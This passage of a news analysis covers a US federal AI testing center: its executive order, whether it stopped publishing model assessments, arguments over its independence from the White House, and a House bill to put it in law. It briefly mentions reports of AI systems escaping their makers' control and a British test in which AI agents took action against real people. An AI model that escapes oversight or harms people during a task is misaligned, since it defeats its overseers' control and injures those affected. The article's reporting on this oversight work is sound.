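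The 30 days are a maximum, so a company could stay within the framework by offering the government only a weekend, which is far too short for a thorough test. The center already had voluntary agreements with developers. The June order gave this kind of testing the president's backing but didn't give the center the power to require it.

Reuters describes the center as having a role in the framework but doesn't specify it. The order's chain of consultation gives some idea of that role. In the May draft, the chain led directly to the director of NIST. In the version signed in June, it runs to the commerce secretary, acting "through" that director, who has also been the center's acting head since July. The change gave the Commerce Department a formal place in the chain, but in October the White House was planning to take over the center's senior staff.

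In September, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump offered leading AI companies a similarly vague safety pact and asked for "tremendous self-policing". The center would be an obvious body to check whether the companies keep their promises, but the administration has not said how it will monitor them, according to ABC News.

### Did the center stop publishing?

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking in August why the center's reports on AI systems had stopped. The center's list of publications on the NIST website seems to contradict this. It includes an assessment of the Chinese model GLM-5.3, practices for handling incidents while training and evaluating models, and a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains by using a model.

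The list doesn't show when each item appeared, but other details help narrow down the dates. The assessment mentions the release of GLM-5.3's weights, which Z.ai held back until about the end of August, so the center must have published the assessment after that. The incident practices carry the name CAISSI, so they came after the order of 29 September. The public can comment on the draft uplift guide until 22 February 2027. If the center allowed 90 days or fewer for comments, it released the draft on or after 24 November, more than two weeks after the Associated Press story.

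Most likely, the center stopped publishing assessments for a while and then resumed, so the report was fair when it appeared or only slightly too strong. But a pause doesn't fully explain the question from Congress, because the center had published assessments of two Chinese models in July, and a few weeks without another would hardly be a sudden stop.

Congress may have been asking about American models. Every assessment of a particular model on the list since June 2025 concerns a Chinese one. The last published test of an American model on its own seems to come from the center's joint work with Britain in late 2024, when it was still the US AISI. If Congress was complaining about this gap, the complaint is serious because most Americans use American models, but the gap began long before the center was renamed CAISSI.

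The two newest documents are relevant to safety, although the center published them under a name that contains neither "safety" nor "security". Uplift studies are among the tests that the Network left out of its first guidance, and they come closer to measuring real danger than exam questions do. Judging by its title, the document on incidents should be useful in a case like the British institute's, in which AI agents took action against real people during a test.

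### The argument over independence

Critics of the White House arrangement fear that officials will politicize decisions about cyberattacks and biological weapons, or soften the center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts". Others thought closeness to Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money.

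Suppose the center finds, three weeks before a launch, that a new American model gives real help to someone trying to make a pathogen. A tester with direct access to the White House could probably get the company's attention faster than a NIST scientist. But the White House also wants American companies to stay ahead of Chinese ones, and it could decide that nobody outside the government needs to know about the finding.

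The critics have the better case on publication. The Associated Press compared the center with the federal agency that crash-tests cars, analyses the results and publishes them. Buyers trust those results partly because the testers don't also promote the cars. An informal reporting line is especially hard to check, because it may leave no record of who asked to change or withhold a finding.

They may overrate how independent the center was before, though. It answered to Lutnick, a member of Trump's cabinet, who attached his own boasts about American AI to its first report on DeepSeek. Being in the Commerce Department also didn't protect the center's director in April. NIST did give the center a reputation for neutral measurement and a habit of explaining its methods, but it could lose both even if its staff never changed a test result.

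The argument about money is weaker. The White House can ask for a larger budget, but Congress sets the center's budget, and members of both parties already wanted to give it more money.

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would write the center into law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only permits spending, so Congress would still have to provide the money separately each year.

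Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" for the center's duties. He proposed $100 million, which would give the center slightly more than the British institute, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the bill's limit on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher budget but didn't want to endanger the bill.

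The bill would name the body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, restoring the initials CAISI. The name replaces "standards" with "security", the word Britain had chosen, and still leaves out "safety". Obernolte chose it before Trump's order. The order doesn't override statutes, so "AI" would return to the center's legal name if the bill passed in that form.

A law would matter more than the wording, since the US body has so far changed its name and tasks without one. A statute can set what a public body does and whom it answers to, and a president can't undo that with an executive order. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have also drafted a broader bill that would combine a legal basis for the center with rules on frontier models and limits on many state AI laws, which may tie the center's future to a more contentious fight. Unless both chambers pass one of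 these bills before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, supporters will have to start again in the next one.
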